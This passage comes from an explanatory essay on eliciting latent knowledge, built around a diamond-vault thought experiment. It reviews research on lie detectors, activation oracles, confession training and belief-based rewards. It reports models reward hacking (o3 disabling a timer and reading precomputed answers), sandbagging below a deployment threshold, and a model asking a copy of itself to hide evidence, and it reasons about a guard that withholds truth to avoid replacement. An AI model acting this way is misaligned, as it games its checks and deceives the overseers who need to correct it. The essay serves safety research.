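It learned to do this from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words before or after a given activation. None of the examples came from a model with a secret, but when Karvonen and colleagues applied it to the models from the secret-keeping study, it identified the coded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of reading activations. It found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4%.

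An oracle can also get the right answer by reconstructing the text that the model was reading and answering from that. Researchers call this text inversion, and it is close to what the human simulator does with the footage. The oracle would seem to report the model's knowledge, but it would be useless to the vault's owner because it would miss anything that a careful reader of the text would miss.

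To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues taught some models facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods. They then showed a model only a sentence like "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle what she liked to eat. The oracle couldn't get the answer by reconstructing the text, because the text didn't contain it. Oracles for the openly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. At least some of what the oracles reported therefore came from the models' knowledge. The low scores may partly reflect how poorly the models had learned the facts, since they answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

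*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that text inversion still makes oracles hard to evaluate. It finds faults in two of the three kinds of training data, and proposes better conversational examples and the use of activations from several layers at once. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracle often guesses when it has little information, because nobody trained it to express doubt. An owner who got a confident "Yes" could not tell whether the oracle had found the diamond or guessed.

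In the test with invented people, someone who read only the prompt would not know what Maria Silva likes to eat, whereas the vault's owner is sure that the diamond is safe and the reporter has to contradict them. The models that hide the user's gender are closer to the vault case, because a reader would probably believe their denial.

### Catching a model in a lie

Another way to look for hidden knowledge is to ask whether a model is lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, evaluated four lie detectors in *Did you lie?*. They first prompted 31 models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. They then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to hide something, such as a habit of deliberately failing maths questions asked in English.

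The results are in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag. Guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Models prompted to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe on the answer itself** | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| **Classifier on replies to 50 unrelated questions** | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| **Probe on the reply to "did you lie?"** | 0.81 | 0.65 |

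The fourth detector, a language model that read the other model's written reasoning, still scored 0.82 on the trained models. But it had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had discarded any response in which the model's reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

They did this because it is hard to know whether a model is lying. Researchers often label an answer as a lie if the model gives the right answer in other circumstances. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes such a rule for Liars' Bench, a widely used set of honest and dishonest replies. A reply counts as a lie if somebody told the model to deceive and the model got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. Such labels are less convincing when training produced the false answer. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may only have learned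 to say it. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven existing families of such models and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

The researchers' own models passed a stricter check. One model was trained to believe that the user is a woman but to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it used feminine forms. Across a range of such tasks, the gender models built on the newer of two base models acted on the belief 78% of the time. The researchers acknowledge a circularity in this test. To show that a model holds a hidden belief, they have to detect the belief in some other way, so the test can only include lies that somebody can already detect.

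For trivia questions, the truth is also what well-informed people believe, so a detector that flagged answers contradicting common knowledge would do well on the first test. The detectors did much worse on the second test, where somebody who read the model's denial would often be wrong. The tests also differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that the gap between truth and belief caused the drop. Training seems to be responsible for the drop in the "did you lie?" probe's score, since the probe still scored 0.85 when the researchers used a prompt instead of training to produce the gender models' behaviour.

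A lie detector might miss the human simulator for another reason. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model knows at that moment that it is lying. A simulator that works out the owner's conclusion from the footage may never compare that conclusion with what the predictor represents, so there may be no sign of lying to detect.

### When an opinion is easier to find than the truth

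In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few tests that directly separates the truth from somebody's opinion. They gave language models two solutions to a school maths problem, only one of them correct, and said that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random, so the character was wrong about half the time. The researchers tried to identify the correct solution with methods that either used no labels or learned only from labels on an easier task.

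The character's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods find whatever is most prominent in the model's activations, and that an opinion is more prominent than grammar. A second experiment used public statements about politics. When the question was whether a statement was true, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its truth.

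The researchers also tested what happens when nearly all the training examples are alike, as they would be in a vault where thefts are rare. They trained methods to find malicious computer commands using examples that were almost all safe (99%) or all safe (100%). None of the methods trained on these examples scored above 0.75 on the ranking measure that Mallen and colleagues used. A probe trained instead on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on a smaller one.

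The methods were also overconfident. On a mixture of maths answers and political opinions, they often assigned about as much confidence to the opinions, which have no correct answer, as to the maths. Combining several methods helped in some cases but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues worry most that such failures would go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they had no correct answers to check against.

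The 10-point drop left most of the accuracy in place, so these methods were not simply reporting the character's opinion. The models were small by 2026 standards and had to answer without first reasoning in writing. Still, the experiment shows that a person's stated belief can make such a method give wrong answers, even without any reward for agreement.

### Does honest answering generalise?

The optimistic reading is based on how often these methods worked in situations outside their training. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions kept finding the right answers to Bob's hard ones, and did so more reliably in more capable models. Activation oracles found secrets without having been trained on any model that had one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites other evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that these estimates improve with scale. The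 students that outperformed their weak teachers are also consistent with this reading. If models generally represent the truth in a form that is easy to find, training may produce something close to the direct translator without any special penalty.

Mallen and colleagues note that a method can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the people it helps, as long as it makes different mistakes. In the vault, the owner misses 50 thefts in 1,000 nights. A reporter that detects 80% of those would leave only 10 unnoticed. A human simulator could have the same overall accuracy as this reporter and still detect none of the 50.

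Sceptics reply that researchers know the answers to all the questions in these tests, and that other people could usually work them out too. A method that reports what a competent person would say can therefore pass most of the tests. Researchers also tend to keep the methods that do well on such questions, which could favour human simulators unnoticed. The models in these experiments learned mostly from human writing, so their concepts are probably closer to ours than those of the predictor that ARC worried about.

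The sceptics are right about most of the results so far, but a test can avoid the problem. The experimenters must know the right answers, but the labels can come from people who don't. Researchers could show the vault programs to programmers who have only a minute to read each one, train a probe on the programs they judged correctly, and test it on the ones that fooled them. On those programs, the direct translator and the human simulator would give opposite answers. Such a test would cover only tampering that the experimenters had thought of, but none of the experiments described here has gone that far.

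## Would an honest reporter give us an agent with the intended goal?

Suppose the vault's owner had a reporter that always translated directly. The owner would find out if the diamond was gone, but something would still have to guard it. The owner could use the reporter to train the guard, rewarding the guard only when the reporter indicates that the diamond is safe.

Christiano and colleagues hoped for something like this on a much larger scale. Like many researchers, they divide the problem of making AI safe into two parts. Outer alignment means finding a reward that we would be happy for an AI to maximise. Inner alignment means making sure the trained AI pursues what the reward stands for, and doesn't just behave well during training. They thought a worst-case solution to ELK might be enough for outer alignment and would probably help with inner alignment.

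### How to replace Cakey

Their example is Cakey, the imaginary baking AI that ends up forcing everybody to rate its cakes 10 out of 10. The plan is to obtain Cakey's skill without training an AI to maximise cake ratings:

1. **Find instructions.** Search for instructions that would let a person with a lot of AI assistance bake cakes as delicious as Cakey's.
2. **Translate them.** The most helpful instructions may be impenetrable, such as "run this physics simulation". A solution to ELK would connect the model of the world inside them to things people care about, such as whether other people are alive.
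3. **Score possible futures.** The person uses this knowledge to score predicted futures, roughly by whether people stay safe, keep their options open and get to make the important decisions later.
4. **Train on the scores.** A model learns to imitate the scores and supplies the reward for a new AI, "Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey".

A coup would earn the original Cakey perfect ratings, but it would score badly in step 3. The person scoring that future could ask what had happened to the people in it, and would learn that they were under constant surveillance.

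Christiano and colleagues think that step 2 contains much of the difficulty. For step 3, which might look harder, they use delegation to try to avoid requiring anybody to know what a good future is. The owner compares possible versions of themselves tomorrow, perhaps one who has eaten and one who has missed a meal, and picks the one they would rather trust with the next decision. That person picks a successor in the same way, and so on. The last person in the chain, who has had a very long time to learn and reflect, judges the action that the AI is considering today. The chain exists only in the AI's predictions. Each choice depends on ordinary facts about the near future, so a reporter that answers only simple, unambiguous questions might be enough.

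An AI might find it easier to manipulate the people in a possible future than to help them. Christiano and colleagues would therefore have somebody outside that future score it, so that the AI gains nothing by making its inhabitants easy to please. They also consider unnoticed influence, such as a ten-second advertisement that leads a person to devote their life to paperclips five years later. The owner could compare that person with the versions of themselves who saw other advertisements, nearly all of whom would dislike the result. Christiano and colleagues describe these ideas as rough and expect them to change.

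### The reporter's answer becomes a signal

Christiano and colleagues warn that even if all four steps work, step 4 may produce an AI that behaves well in training and seeks power once it is in use. They suggest applying the method of step 1 to the agent, so that people could learn what it knows without having to use it.

ARC also expected techniques for ELK to help here, since solving either problem requires a way to favor an honest policy over another with the same loss. But a penalty that solves one problem may not solve the other. ARC's penalties are for selecting between reporters that read the same predictor. Once developers have an honest reporter, they still need a way to choose between two guards that earn the same reward from it.

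The honest reporter does help the owner a great deal. A photograph over the lens no longer earns reward, and the owner can train the guard on tampering that no human could detect. This puts the owner in the same position as the CoinRun researchers, who corrected most of the problem by moving the coin in a few training levels. A correct reward lets developers rule out many wrong goals, though it doesn't determine the agent's goal.

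It can't rule out a goal about the reporter's answer. Let *V* be 1 if the diamond is safe and 0 if it isn't, and let *A* be 1 if the reporter says that it is safe. As long as nobody interferes with the reporter,

*A* = *V*

on every training night. A guard that wants *V* to be 1 and a guard that wants *A* to be 1 therefore earn the same reward. Lemma 1, which Friedl and colleagues proved for goals in general, covers this case, so an indifferent training method may produce either guard. The two behave differently once the guard is able to change *A* without changing *V*, for instance by replacing the reporter's software.

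The owner could train a second reporter to watch the first, and punish the guard for interfering. That would rule out a goal about the first reporter's answer, but not a goal about the second's. However many reporters the owner adds, training must still adjust the guard using some number. A goal about that number would fit any training data, though training may be unlikely to produce that goal.

The owner can narrow the gap by asking questions before the guard acts. If a plan involves replacing the reporter's software, the answers from today's reporter can reveal this, and the owner can reject the plan. A system that scores each plan with today's reporter therefore has less incentive to tamper than a guard rewarded the next morning. This works only if the predictor foresees the tampering and somebody asks about it.

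ARC didn't design its reporter to answer questions about what the guard wants, although asking it directly might seem simpler. Christiano and colleagues focused on facts about the outside world partly to avoid claims about what an AI is "trying" to do. The owner also has no correctly labelled goals to train the reporter on, and a guard that acts from habit may not represent any goal that a reporter could translate.

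### Four vaults

A vault's reporter can be a translator or a simulator, and its guard can have an outcome goal or a signal goal, which gives four combinations. Suppose a thief comes on each of 1,000 simulated nights. A guard with the outcome goal stops 900 of the thieves. The other 100 take the diamond, and 20 of those leave a convincing photograph over the camera lens. A guard with a signal goal, here the owner's approval, ignores the thieves and tapes up its own photograph, which fools the owner on 990 nights. Each morning, the owner asks the reporter whether the diamond is still there. For now, nobody tampers with the reporter, and the owner doesn't act on the answers.

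| Reporter | Guard's goal | Thefts | Thefts reported | Thefts not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct translator** | Outcome | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| **Human simulator** | Outcome | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| **Direct translator** | Signal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| **Human simulator** | Signal | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |

A vault can have an honest reporter and a bad guard, because the guard's goal determines how many thefts happen and the reporter determines how many of them the owner hears about.

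The reporter matters more once the owner uses its answers to choose a guard. The direct translator reports 100 thefts under the guard that protects the diamond and 1,000 under the guard that tapes up photographs, so the owner keeps the first guard. The human simulator reports 80 and 10, so the owner keeps the second. An honest reporter is therefore very useful for finding a better guard, although it doesn't guarantee one.

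A human simulator can also make a good guard worse. Suppose the guard sees a thief coming and moves the diamond to a hidden safe. The camera shows an empty pedestal, so the simulator reports that the diamond is gone, and the owner punishes the guard for protecting it. If this happens often, training will push the guard towards keeping the diamond on display.

The third row of the table would change if the owner rewarded the guard according to the translator's answers. The guard would get no reward for photographs, so it would have to stop thieves or interfere with the reporter. If it stops thieves, the owner gets the right behaviour from a guard with the wrong goal, and may be satisfied with that as long as the reporter is secure.

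### Rewarding an agent for what it believes

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies a small version of the photograph trick. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. It earns a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses one for each rock. In one variant, the reward depends on the agent's view of four nearby squares, and two special squares let the agent add a fake diamond or a fake rock to that view. The agent earns the most by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

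One solution, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Bill Hibbard, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs. An agent that plans with a model of the world keeps a belief state, *B*, which summarises what it has seen and done. The reward depends on *B* instead of the latest image. A guard that tapes up a photograph sees a diamond on the pedestal, but it also knows about the tape. The trick doesn't make it more confident that the real diamond is there, so it earns no extra reward.

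Something has to read *B*, however, and different models can store the same belief differently. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% confident that the world is in the first of two states. One model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the first state is "the diamond is safe" and the reward is the first number. A guard with the first model earns 0.9 for being confident that the diamond is safe. A guard with the second model earns only 0.1 for the same belief and would earn 0.9 for being confident that the diamond was gone, so the reward encourages it to lose the diamond.

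Everitt and colleagues therefore add a condition. Belief-based rewards work only if the reward function can accurately determine from the agent's belief state whether it has done the task. Otherwise, the agent may be able to earn reward by entering belief states that the reward function misreads. The reward function therefore needs a direct translator. A human simulator would extract the expected footage from *B* and report that the diamond was on the pedestal, so the agent would still be rewarded for the photograph. Everitt and colleagues argue that the belief states are readable in principle, because an agent that doesn't tamper with its model keeps a stable relationship between its beliefs and the world. They don't provide a way to find the translation.

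Further training is another difficulty, because if it changes how the guard stores its beliefs, the old reward function may misread them. A guard that foresees this could have a reason to prevent changes to its model, even ones that would make it better at stopping thieves. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if it will always use its present model, and so has no reason to protect that model. The owner of such a guard would still have to update the translation whenever the guard learned something new.

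The guard's beliefs also have to include the diamond's location, which a model trained on prediction may not track if no future observation could reveal it. The reward function can help by rewarding the guard only when it is confident, say at least 99% sure, that the diamond is safe. The guard then has a reason to keep the lens clear and check the pedestal.

Everitt and colleagues combine belief-based rewards with an agent that judges the future by its present reward function. Under their assumptions, this agent has no incentive to tamper with its inputs or its reward function. But their analysis assumes that the agent maximises the specified reward, and they say their work concerns only outer alignment. A network trained on belief-based rewards might learn to care about the diamond, or about the number that the reward function computes from its beliefs. Either goal is still possible, though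 the designers have removed one of the easiest ways to earn reward without doing the task.

### Would a guard with the right goal tell the truth?

Friedl and colleagues say a solution to ELK must produce an agent that is both good at its original task and honest. These are separate requirements because honesty concerns the agent's beliefs, not its goal.

If the guard and the reporter are separate, the guard could have the right goal while the reporter misleads the owner, because the owner trains the reporter on human labels and the guard's concern for the diamond has no effect on that training. The second row of the table shows this case, in which 20 thefts go unreported.

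Suppose instead that a single agent both guards the diamond and answers the owner's questions. If it only wants to keep the diamond safe, it will give whichever answer best serves that goal. Often that will be the truth. For example, if a thief nearly gets in through a skylight, telling the owner might lead to a repair that raises the agent's success rate from 90% to 95%.

But the owner might instead lose confidence in the guard. Suppose there is no way to repair the skylight, and the owner would respond to the news by replacing the guard half of the time. The replacement would succeed only 80% of the time. Honesty then gives the diamond a

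0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.85

chance of being safe, compared with 0.90 if the guard keeps quiet. A guard that cares only about the diamond will keep quiet, even though it wants exactly what the owner asked it to want.

This guard's goal seems never to have been quite the intended one, because the owner also wanted to know about the skylight. Most people who hire a guard want to be able to replace it, and a goal that covered everything they wanted would include telling them the truth. But developers couldn't expect honesty to follow from a concern for the diamond. They would have to train it as part of the goal, including in cases where honesty makes the diamond less safe. And a guard that wanted to inform the owner might still lack a good way to translate what it knew into human terms.

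### A model that admits it cheated

Researchers can compare what current language models do with what they say about it, although these models are not perfect reporters and may not be agents with a single goal. METR, an organisation that evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, gave OpenAI's o3 and other models software and AI research tasks, and found that they sometimes tried to get a high score without doing the work (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program looked up the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and disabled part of the mechanism that timed the program.

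METR then asked o3 10 times whether its plan for this task followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that similar behaviour matched what the user wanted.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. An early version cheated in 0.7% of runs on one broad set of software tasks, but more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests the difference may be because the model could see the entire scoring function in the research tasks, though those tasks may also have been harder. On one research task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. These figures may be too low, because METR's methods for detecting cheating missed some cases.

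METR also ran one task 20 times with each of several added instructions. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the problem in the intended way, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of the 20 runs. METR thinks the model could probably recognize this scenario as contrived. Human testers, who were paid more for better scores, almost never used tricks of this kind, although they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

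These results resemble the third row of the table, where the report is accurate but the agent does something nobody wanted. But they don't show that o3 was a direct translator. Anyone who understood the plan could see that looking up the answer wasn't what the user had asked for, so a human simulator would also have said "no". METR asked about a plan that was already in the conversation, whereas the vault's owner needs to know something that isn't visible in the footage.

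### Rewarding a confession

OpenAI has tried to train this kind of honesty directly. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that produces a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. The score has no effect on the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated can keep its reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

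OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed could be much higher. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to more than a fifth of its misbehaviour. OpenAI says that almost all the missed cases came from genuine confusion, for instance because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't notice its mistake.

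In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak model to judge both the main answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. Over training, the weak judge scored the main answers higher, while a stronger judge scored them lower. The confessions still became more accurate, and by the end of training the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had failed to follow the instructions.

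*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) explains why the same weak judge could encourage cheating in a model's answer and honesty in its confession. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling them. The trick then earns more reward. In the confession, a false claim to have solved the problem might also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge. But the model can instead admit the trick and point to the code that carries it out, which doesn't require solving the hard problem. If the judge accepts this admission more than 50% of the time, honesty earns more reward.

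The experiment with the weak judge is unusually direct evidence that training a system to report honestly doesn't necessarily improve its conduct. The same network's confessions became more honest while its letters got worse. OpenAI didn't expect the training to improve conduct, and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

Rewarding confessions may not improve an agent's conduct, even if developers use them for that purpose, as the four-step plan uses honest answers. In the vault, suppose an account earns 1 point if the judge accepts it, and the judge accepts 95% of true accounts. The guard does best by faking the camera image and admitting it, which earns 0.99 + 0.95 = 1.94 points on average, compared with 0.90 + 0.95 = 1.85 for guarding the diamond and saying so.

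Now suppose the owner cancels the whole night's reward whenever the guard admits faking the image or the judge catches it in a lie. Admitting the fake then earns nothing, and faking the image and denying it earns 1.99 times the probability that the judge believes the denial. Guarding still earns 1.85, so it is the best choice unless the judge believes more than about 93% of false denials. The new rule would make the guard behave better under a good judge, but if the guard still faked the image, it would also deny doing so. With a perfect reporter in place of the judge, no denial would work, and the guard could profit from a fake image only by interfering with the reporter.

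METR gives a related warning that punishing models whenever a monitor catches them cheating discourages some cheating but also rewards cheating the monitor can't detect. METR suggests using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring system and fixing those, without punishing the model.

A confession also covers less than the report the vault's owner needs, because it describes only the model's own conduct. A model that deliberately cheated can usually provide evidence of what it did. But a thief's undetectable tampering isn't the model's misconduct, and the judge may have no way to verify a report of it. Barak and colleagues add that a model might confess honestly when asked but not mention problems that nobody thought to ask about.

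Their follow-up tests also include a case in which the model admitted what it had done but not why. In one evaluation, the instructions said that the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%, and some models deliberately give wrong answers to stay below such a threshold. After training on confessions, the model appeared to get worse at confessing to this. The researchers read the missed cases and found that most were borderline, because the model had admitted submitting wrong answers but hadn't explicitly said that it did so to stay below the threshold. An owner could therefore get an accurate account of the guard's actions and still not learn its goal.

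### What cheating shows about a goal

Models were still cheating in evaluations in 2026. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. The model exploited faults in the test environment and used methods the tasks prohibited, in some cases to get information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR notes that a model's rate of cheating can also depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks.

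There was enough cheating to make the model's abilities hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of work by a skilled human, that a model can complete half the time. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| **Count them as failures** | 11.3 hours |
| **Leave them out** | 71 hours |
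| **Count them as successes** | Over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable. The second has a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

A model that behaves like this may not have high scores as a goal. METR pointed out in 2025 that models receive no reward for their scores in its evaluations. The cheating is evidence that similar behaviour was rewarded in training and that the model now does it elsewhere. That could happen because the model acquired a goal about scores, or because training strengthened a habit of looking for shortcuts whenever a task resembles its training tasks.

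One of METR's examples might be such a habit. In a programming task, the agent often wrongly assumed that the answers to the problems were available and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as cheating because training might have taught the agent to do it. But an agent that wanted a high score and mistakenly believed the answers were there would have done the same, so the example doesn't show whether the agent was acting from habit or seeking a high score.

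A model might also cheat because it misunderstands the task and treats it as a puzzle in which unusual solutions are welcome, especially in cybersecurity exercises, where breaking into things is often the point. Or it could have a quite different goal and cheat in training because a high score protects that goal from further changes.

The models' own reports help narrow this down. o3 said 10 times out of 10 that its plan didn't follow the user's intention, which is good evidence that it understood the task. So it wasn't simply trying to do what the user wanted and getting it wrong. But we can't tell from these answers whether it cheated because it had a goal about scores or out of habit. METR's extra instructions don't settle this either, because they told o3 not to cheat but left the scoring in place.

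A better test would change what the model believes about the scoring, since a habit needn't depend on those beliefs. Højmark and colleagues did this with o3 and found that its behaviour changed with its beliefs about the grader. This is better evidence for a signal goal than cheating alone.

Less cheating wouldn't prove that a model had the intended goal either. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI detected and reported it, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. But in some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if future models show much less misbehaviour, because they may have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, if the vault's owner stops finding photographs over the lens, the guard may have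 started to protect the diamond or found a better way to fake the image.
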